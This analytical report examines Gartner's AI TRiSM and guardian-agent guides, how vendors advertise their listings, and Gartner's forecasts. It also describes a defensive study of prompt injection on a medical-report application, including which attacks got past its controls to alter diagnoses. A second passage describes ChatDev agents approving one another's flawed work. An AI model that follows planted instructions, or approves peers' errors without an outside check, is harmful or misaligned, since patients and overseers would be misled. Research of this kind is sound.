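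According to *Gartner Market Guide for Guardian Agents (Feb 2026)*, a set of unsigned notes on the guide, a product that can only monitor and not enforce doesn't qualify as a guardian agent. The guide separates "sentinels", which gather context and assess the condition of the agents, from "operatives", which use that information to act. It also recommends that a guardian agent try checks that use few resources before those that use more. For an agent that issues refunds, a fixed rule could stop any refund above a certain sum. A statistical check could then flag an agent that issues ten times its usual number. Only after that would a language model judge whether a customer's complaint justifies a refund, unless the stakes or the ambiguity are high enough to go straight to the model.

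Gartner distinguishes six ways to deliver this supervision, and Orchid Security's article in The Hacker News describes the weaknesses of each. A standalone platform collects records from many agents but often can't stop them. A gateway can stop an agent, but only if the agent's traffic goes through it. A module inside an agent platform reacts quickly but covers only that platform. An extension to the software that coordinates agents' work is useful only if a company runs its agents through such software. Splitting the job between local devices and the cloud reduces delay but is harder to build. The last approach relies on shared standards and interfaces, which are still immature.

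Much of the technology for supervising AI agents is ordinary software. Gartner says that guardian agents "are evolving from a collection of services to autonomous agents" (quoted by Cato Networks) and that most deployments are still prototypes or pilots.

### Who supervises the supervisor

Cloud companies and makers of agent platforms are adding their own guardian functions, but Gartner argues that customers also need an independent layer. An agent built on one company's cloud may read a database on another, call a tool from a third supplier and hand part of the job to an agent elsewhere. The first cloud company can supervise only the activity on its own systems. According to AgilePoint's *Market Guide for Guardian Agents*, Gartner found that none of the hyperscalers, the largest cloud companies, offered a complete solution. The argument extends advice from the 2025 guide, which Lasso Security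 (2025) summarises as staying independent of any single AI model or provider.

The point about coverage is sound, although many of the companies repeating it sell independent guardian agents. Independence also has drawbacks. A guardian agent that can monitor and stop agents everywhere needs wide access, which makes it an attractive target, and it still relies on each platform for data on what the agents are doing. A guardian agent from a different vendor may still run on the same underlying model as the agent it watches, in which case both may well make the same mistakes.

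ITPro's *Enterprises are worried about agentic AI security risks* (2025) made the broader objection in its headline, which summarized Gartner's answer to the risks of agents as "just adding more AI agents". Gartner's own claim that AI agents "simply can't be trusted to follow instructions as intended", quoted by Holistic AI, strengthens this objection, because a guardian agent is also an AI agent with instructions to follow.

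According to the unsigned notes, Gartner's reply is a set of "guards for the guardians". A company should give each guardian agent its own identity and as little access as possible, filter its inputs and outputs, restrict it to approved actions that someone can reverse, watch for odd behaviour, and keep logs that nobody can alter. These controls are mostly conventional, so the chain of supervisors ends in ordinary software and people. They limit the harm a guardian agent can do by acting wrongly, but they help less when it wrongly approves something, because the log entry looks much like one for a correct approval.

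Agents can also reinforce one another's errors. *TRiSM for Agentic AI*, a review by Shaina Raza and three colleagues, describes a session in ChatDev, a system where AI agents act as a software team's planner, coder and tester. The plan contained a mistake, and the agents kept approving one another's work because none of them had an outside standard to check it against. A guardian agent would also need an outside standard, such as the account balance itself rather than another agent's report of it.

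Raza and colleagues draw on 180 studies to apply the four 2023 pillars to systems of several agents. Explaining a decision in such a system means finding out which agent contributed what. A company can log the agents' messages, or remove one agent's contribution and see whether the outcome changes. ModelOps has to cover the agents' written instructions as well as their models, and include simulations of the whole team before release. Security measures have to stop a compromised agent from passing bad instructions to the others, and privacy protections have to cover any memory the agents share. The review sorts the risks into attacks, data leaks, agents that reinforce each other's errors, and behaviour that appears only when agents interact.

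The review proposes two measures, one for how well agents work together and one for how correctly and efficiently they use tools, but it reports no experiments. It also suggests a trust score, T = (C + R + I) ÷ S, where C is credibility, R is reliability, I is alignment with the user and S is how far the agent pursues its own goals. S is the hardest of these to measure, and when it is small, a slight error in it affects the score far more than the other quantities do. An agent with 0.8 for each of C, R and I scores 24 if S is 0.1 and 240 if S is 0.01.

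### A test in a medical application

In *Why Trust Your Agent?*, Kearns (2026) ran the kind of experiment that the review lacks, on an application that writes medical reports, some of them on Covid-19 cases with chest X-rays. The patient records were synthetic. The baseline reproduced the application's original design, in which a single agent had every tool and all the data. The application assembled the agent's prompts on the user's side, where a logged-in user could alter them, and different users' requests shared one conversation.

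The redesign splits the work among four agents. One directs requests without seeing patient data, one finds patient records, one compares X-rays and one writes the report. The application builds the prompts on its server, and no agent keeps a conversation history. A filter screens each request for signs of attack, a policy file lists the tools each agent may call, and another check examines the agents' responses.

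Kearns ran both versions with five small, cheap models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, producing 800 reports and making 500 attack attempts. Each attack tried to slip instructions to the agents by one of three routes:

| Measure | Baseline | Redesign |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks through reference records that succeeded | 31% | 10% |
| Attacks through clinical text fields that succeeded | 42% | 25% |
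| Attacks through altered requests that succeeded | 59% | Not run |
| Accurate reports | 72.5% | 86.5% |

The first two reductions are statistically significant. Kearns didn't run the altered requests against the redesign because the text that users could alter no longer reaches its prompts. The extra safety measures added a median of 5 to 72 seconds to report times, depending on the model and type of report. Covid-19 reports cost 51% more with the smallest model, while no other model's cost per report rose by more than a fifth.

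Forty-three attacks succeeded against the baseline and failed against the redesign, while five did the reverse. Kearns could trace only a minority of the 43 to a particular control:

| How Kearns measured the control | Controls |
|---|---|
| Singly, through its own logs | Policy file (6 of the 43); screening filter (at most 6) |
| Only as part of the redesign | Prompts built on the server; data divided between agents; no conversation history; response check |
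| Not at all | Fairness of outputs; protection against poisoned memory; version control; logging of agents' calls; evidence from non-generative tools |

Even the policy file and the filter were never tested separately with everything else held constant. The logs record which attacks each one stopped, but this is weaker evidence because another control might have stopped the same attacks. The other 31 attacks could have failed for any of several reasons.

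The baseline was also easy to beat because it let users edit the prompts, which is a basic mistake. A single agent without that flaw would have been a fairer comparison, and Kearns names this as the next experiment. Kearns wrote both the attacks and the filter's reference phrases, scored the results alone, knowing which version produced each one, and ran each attack once per model. Kearns works for a partner of Mendix, whose platform the application uses, but neither company funded the study.

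The study is better evidence for the controls than for AI TRiSM. Kearns treats the framework as five principles (governance, trustworthiness, fairness, reliability and data protection), which match neither the 2023 pillars nor the 2025 layers. These principles are loose enough that the attack filter counts as a fairness measure. Giving software only the access it needs is a much older idea than AI TRiSM, and a developer who had never heard of Gartner could have arrived at much the same redesign.

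Kearns sorted the attacks by goal after seeing the results, so the breakdown is exploratory. Attacks with goals outside the report, such as extracting data or misusing tools, succeeded 21.7% of the time against the baseline and 2.5% against the redesign, and none obtained a patient record. Of the 35 attacks that still worked against the redesign, 32 targeted the Covid-19 finding itself. Attacks on the finding through the clinical text fields succeeded 23 times out of 30 against the baseline and 22 times against the redesign.

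Access limits can't stop these attacks, because the agent that writes the report has to read the clinical notes and state a diagnosis. A runtime check may miss them too, since the false report looks like any other and goes to someone authorized to see it. Kearns suggests taking the diagnostic values directly from the X-ray software and writing them into the report after the language model has finished, so that no text the model reads can change them. A person would then review any remaining differences between the model's summary and those values. Kearns has not yet tested the idea.

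## How vendors use the label, and the forecasts they quote

Most buyers will come across AI TRiSM in a vendor's announcement rather than in an experiment like Kearns's. These announcements are similar because Gartner sets the rules for them and sells vendors some of the material in them.

### From listing to sales lead

When Gartner names a company as a representative vendor in a Market Guide, Gartner's *Content Compliance Policy* allows the company to announce that Gartner "named", "recognized" or "identified" it. The company may not say that Gartner "featured" or "highlighted" it, or imply that inclusion is an award. It must quote Gartner word for word, and it can't quote anything Gartner wrote about a particular company, including itself. Gartner's compliance staff check the draft and can amend it. If a company breaks the rules, Gartner can ban it from quoting Gartner for up to three months.

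Under these rules, a vendor may claim that a listing validates its product only if it presents the claim as its own opinion. *Content Compliance Checklist*, a help page for vendors, gives a model sentence in which the company reports the recognition and adds "we believe this is due to" some strength. AppSOC, which sells AI security and governance software, followed this pattern when it announced its listing in the 2025 guide, writing that "in our view" Gartner had recognized it for its operational governance and runtime controls. A reader who misses that phrase would mistake AppSOC's opinion of itself for Gartner's.

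Next, the vendor can pay to license the report and distribute copies, called reprints. These are the main way for people who aren't Gartner clients to read a whole guide, and readers usually have to give their contact details to get one. Gartner advertises reprints as a way to "generate high-quality leads". It says that more than 1,100 enterprises use them and that over 3 million people a year read its licensed reports. In another help page, Fred tells vendors that the web page offering the report "has one job", getting qualified leads to fill out the form. Gartner's *Reprint Focused Guidelines* require vendors to take the form down when the licence ends.

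IBM offers the 2025 AI TRiSM guide on a page with such a form. IBM introduces AI TRiSM as a framework for bringing separate teams together, then presents two of its products, Guardium AI Security and watsonx.governance, as a joint solution for doing so.

IBM's page also carries the disclaimer that Gartner requires, in which Gartner states that it "does not endorse any vendor, product or service" in its research and that readers should not construe its opinions as "statements of fact". Mavrakis is more direct in *Market Guide Reprint Tips*, where she tells vendors to use a listing to "enhance credibility" while making clear that it reflects "market presence rather than a qualitative assessment". It's hard to do both, because a listing gives a buyer little reason to trust a product more if Gartner hasn't assessed it.

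### Three vendors

As Gartner's categories have changed, ModelOp has changed how it describes itself. In 2021, it presented the first Market Guide as a milestone for ModelOps and recommended its own "powerful ModelOps solution". By February 2025, most of ModelOps had moved into Gartner's AI governance layer, and ModelOp (2025) said it was proud that Gartner had recognized it "for our leadership in AI Governance". Market Guides don't rank vendors, so Gartner had not called any vendor a leader.

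ModelOp went further in a press release that March, describing the guide as a report on "the top companies" and the listing as "prestigious". Its chief executive said that inclusion "validates" the company's ability to help customers scale AI responsibly. Gartner would probably not approve those phrases under its current rules. ModelOp also emphasized that governance sits at the top of Gartner's pyramid, which it took as a sign of importance, though Mindgard calls governance the foundation of the same pyramid.

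In November 2025 ModelOp announced a listing in a different guide, for AI governance platforms, and this time it wrote "we believe". According to OneTrust, a competitor, the later Magic Quadrant for that market covers 13 vendors and places both OneTrust and ModelOp among the Visionaries. Because the Magic Quadrant rates vendors, a buyer learns more from it than from all of ModelOp's earlier announcements.

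Robust Intelligence didn't like its category, explainability and model monitoring. In its 2023 announcement, it said it was honoured to be on the "shortlist" but took a "fundamentally different approach" from other companies in that category. The complaint was fair, since its filter for bad data would have fitted just as well under AI application security. The company also quoted Litan in support and printed Gartner's disclaimer in full.

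Mindgard's page on the 2025 guide is mostly a useful summary of the guide, followed by a sales pitch. Mindgard doesn't claim there that the guide lists it. It reports Gartner's finding that no single vendor addresses every AI risk, then claims capabilities in all four layers, from cataloguing models to confidential computing. Both can be true, since a product can do something in each layer and still miss many risks. But Mindgard also describes itself as "addressing all aspects of AI TRiSM", which is very hard to reconcile with Gartner's finding.

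Eleven months later, Mindgard (2026) described itself more narrowly, presenting its product as security testing that imitates attackers. It announced that Gartner had included it in a January 2026 report, and wrote that its inclusion "validates the need" for such testing. But the report is titled *Emerging Tech: Top-Funded Startups in AI TRiSM*, which suggests that Gartner chose companies largely by how much money they had raised. Funding is some evidence of demand but very little evidence that a product works.

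A buyer who reads only these announcements can't tell what Gartner thought of any of the products. Gartner reasonably forbids quotations about specific companies to avoid appearing to endorse them, so all the public detail about a product comes from its vendor, alongside Gartner's general remarks about the market.

### Gartner's interests and its defence

Gartner earns money from both sides of this market. Technology vendors accounted for roughly $1.2 billion of its contract value in 2024, by its own figures. In its 2025 letter to shareholders, Gartner said it helps executives select AI tools and helps vendors design the "pricing and packaging" of theirs. The research business had a contribution margin of 77%. According to the letter, Gartner now chooses its research subjects by using a neural network to analyse what clients search for and ask about, and analysts write on whatever is most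 in demand.

New categories suit a business that sells reprints. Within about a year of the third AI TRiSM guide, Gartner published its first guides to AI governance platforms, to guardian agents and, according to Sayari (2026), to AI evaluation and observability platforms. Each gave another group of vendors something to announce. But clients were asking about AI agents anyway, which would be enough to explain the new guides, so this pattern doesn't show that Gartner invents markets to sell reprints.

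Gartner (2017) denied being "pay for play" and argued that without independence "we wouldn't have a business". The argument has some force, because most of the contract value comes from customers who buy technology, and they would have little use for advice that vendors had paid for. But it holds only where those customers could notice a bias. They can at least see a suspicious ranking, but a Market Guide doesn't show them which vendors Gartner left out.

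NetScout, a maker of network monitoring tools, sued Gartner for defamation and violation of Connecticut's unfair trade practices law after Gartner ranked it below some competitors in a 2014 Magic Quadrant. In its complaint, quoted in Nicastro's *Vendor Sues Gartner Over Magic Quadrant 'Pay to Play' Model*, NetScout called Gartner's business model "extortionate by its very nature" and alleged that it rewarded clients who spent heavily. Gartner did sell consulting to some of the vendors it rated, as Penn notes in *Tort Law Supreme Court Opinion*. NetScout lost in the trial court in 2017 and again on appeal to the Connecticut Supreme Court, in *NetScout Sys., Inc. v. Gartner, Inc* (2020).

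According to Justia's *Netscout Systems, Inc. v. Gartner, Inc*, the court held on appeal that all of Gartner's statements about NetScout were opinions and so could not support either claim. NetScout also produced no credible evidence that paying Gartner correlated with doing well in its reports, according to Midpage, a legal research site.

Gartner (2020) overstated the outcome when it announced that the case had "affirmed the independence and objectivity of our research". NetScout's failure to prove a link between payment and ranking is some evidence in Gartner's favor, but the court did not certify Gartner's methods. The ruling also concerned a report that rates vendors, so it has little to do with how Gartner draws up a Market Guide.

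Gartner can shape the markets it describes even if it is entirely honest. *The business of expectations* (Pollock and Williams, 2010) describes an English council that was choosing software for managing its dealings with residents. The council favoured a young company that nobody there had heard of, so it asked Gartner for advice. Gartner's analysts hadn't heard of the company either, and advised that its proposal was not necessarily in the council's best interests. The company replied that Gartner had no category for what it sold. Another Gartner analyst then met the company, was impressed, and told the council not to read too much into its obscurity. By then some of the council's team had turned against the company, and the council soon dropped it.

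Pollock and Williams conclude that Gartner's classifications have a strong and lasting influence, partly because people stop noticing them. One purchase is weak evidence for so broad a claim, and an unknown supplier might have lost anyway. Still, their account helps explain why Robust Intelligence accepted a category it disagreed with and argued with it in public, since it would presumably have been left off the list otherwise.

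### The forecasts

Pollock and Williams also watched a Gartner analyst review his old predictions in front of more than 200 people at a conference. In 1996 he had forecast that distance learning would be mainstream on 80% of campuses by 2001. He asked who thought this had come true, and very few people raised their hands. A few more did when he asked how many campuses had courses taught partly online, and he suggested that part of the forecast was on its way. The audience laughed with him at some of his other misses. Pollock and Williams call such predictions "visions let loose", because the firm neither builds on them nor defends them, and being wrong seems to do it little harm.

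The forecasts about AI TRiSM and related markets come from Gartner's press releases and from passages in its guides quoted by vendors, including Palo Alto Networks and Polygraf AI, which sells software for supervising AI agents.

| Made | Forecast | Starting figure |
|---|---|---|
| September 2023, Gartner (2023) | By 2026, a 50% improvement in "adoption, business goals and user acceptance" for AI models at organisations that put AI transparency, trust and security into practice | None |
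| February 2025, Gartner, quoted by Palo Alto Networks | Through 2026, internal policy violations cause at least 80% of unauthorized AI transactions | None |
| February 2025, same source | By 2028, 25% of large organisations have a consolidated information governance team | Under 1% in 2023 |
| June 2025, Gartner | By 2028, 70% of AI applications use systems of several agents | None |
| June 2025, same source | By 2030, guardian agents account for at least 10 to 15% of agentic AI markets | None |
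| February 2026, Gartner, quoted by Polygraf AI | Through 2028, internal policy violations cause at least 80% of unauthorized AI agent transactions | None |
| August 2026, Gartner | By 2029, over half of successful attacks on AI agents exploit weak access controls and planted instructions | None |

The forecast of a 50% improvement is now due, but there is no way to check it. Suppose 40% of a bank's staff use an AI model. A 50% improvement in adoption could mean 60% of staff or, if Gartner meant percentage points, 90%. The comparison could be with the bank's own past or with banks that did nothing about AI risk. "Business goals" has no unit. In the same release, Gartner analyst Mark Horvath suggested that better management of AI models could eliminate "up to 80% of faulty and illegitimate information", a claim that any result from zero to 80% would fit.

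The press made the forecast sound firmer. ITPro's *Gartner urges CISOs to adopt new forms of trust and risk management* reported a prediction about companies three years ahead as something Gartner "found", although it also softened the number to "up to" 50%.

Testing the forecast would require measuring the same outcomes, before and after, in similar companies with and without these practices. The closest evidence in the vendors' announcements is a case study in ModelOp's March 2025 release. The release cites a Gartner analyst's account of a Boston financial company that, after adopting AI governance, got models into use twice as fast and cut the time spent managing them by 67%. The case study reports outcomes, but only for one company and without a comparison, and ModelOp did not state that the company used its software.

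The 80% forecast about unauthorized transactions has a more practical purpose, which is to guide security spending. If most of these transactions come from inside a company, it should spend money on enforcing its own policies before buying more protection against hackers. Polygraf AI quotes the version of the forecast about agents and follows it with "that's exactly what we built".

The claim may well be right in direction, but the number depends on what is counted. If 90 employees each paste a restricted file into a chatbot in one month, and one intruder with a stolen account sends 1,000 requests, staff cause 99% of the incidents but 8% of the transactions. Neither figure measures harm, and the intruder may have done most of it. Companies also can't count what they don't detect, and careful attackers try to look like ordinary users.

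Gartner's wording makes the forecast more likely to come true because it counts "misguided AI behavior" as an internal violation, together with oversharing and unacceptable use. That category then covers nearly everything except a deliberate attack. An AI system that misbehaves because an outsider planted instructions in a document could be classed as either an internal violation or an attack. Palo Alto Networks also quotes a line about a survey of 318 senior executives involved in data security, without connecting it to the forecast. Such a survey could show what executives believe about the causes of incidents, but it would not count transactions.

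A year later Gartner used the same 80% threshold and almost the same words for AI agents. It seems more likely that Gartner reused the figure than that the evidence happened to point to 80% again. Agents are different enough from chatbots that Gartner should have made a new estimate.

The only data in the June 2025 release of the guardian agent forecast come from Gartner's May poll of IT leaders, half of whom were still researching or experimenting with AI agents. The poll gives some indication of demand for agents, but not of what share of spending will go to supervising them. The forecast figure of "at least 10 to 15%" is also odd, since a minimum is normally one number.

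The forecast about information governance teams is much better specified because it includes a population, a date and a starting figure. A later survey could confirm or refute it once someone defines what counts as a consolidated team. It is also the least useful forecast to vendors, which may be why it seldom appears in their advertising.

Some of the intended readers of these forecasts already discount them. One technology chief told Tech Monitor he would happily subscribe to an independent review of what the big analyst firms got right and wrong. Another found predictions useful as background but "never anywhere near specific enough" to plan with.

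### The size of the market

In an August 2026 release, Gartner forecast that spending on "securing AI" would reach $2.8 billion in 2026, $4.8 billion in 2027 and almost $7.7 billion in 2028.

| Segment | 2026 ($ million) | 2027 ($ million) |
|---|---|---|
| AI application security | 508 | 851 |
| AI usage control | 433 | 749 |
| AI governance platforms | 275 | 462 |
| AI gateways | 251 | 429 |
| Other | 1,368 | 2,292 |
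| Total | 2,835 | 4,783 |

"Other" makes up 48% of the total in both years. Gartner calls AI application security the largest category, but "other" is more than two and a half times its size, and Gartner doesn't explain in the release what it includes. So anyone who quotes $4.8 billion as the market for the four named kinds of product is giving almost double Gartner's figure for them.

Quoting the total as the size of the AI TRiSM market would also be a mistake, because the release never uses that name and its segments don't match the four layers. Gartner has published one dollar figure under the TRiSM label since the last guide. According to Mindgard, the January 2026 report put venture funding for early-stage AI TRiSM startups at about $1.7 billion between October 2022 and September 2025. That figure is little help in estimating what customers spend.

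Gartner expects large security companies to buy many of these startups, especially in application security and usage control, where most of the new entrants are. In governance platforms and gateways, it expects established vendors to keep their lead by adding AI features to their existing products. The 2025 guide had already named Palo Alto Networks and Cisco as security companies moving into the field, according to Mindgard. Because a startup may soon be acquired, buyers have a practical reason to ask how easily they could move their catalogue and policies to another product.

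The AI TRiSM label is still in use, though less often in sales and purchasing. Gartner put it in the title of the January 2026 funding report and kept it on the Hype Cycle for AI governance that July, and vendors still publish explanations of it. But new listings now use other names, such as guardian agents and AI governance platforms. A company that calls itself a representative vendor for AI TRiSM is probably referring to a guide from February 2025.
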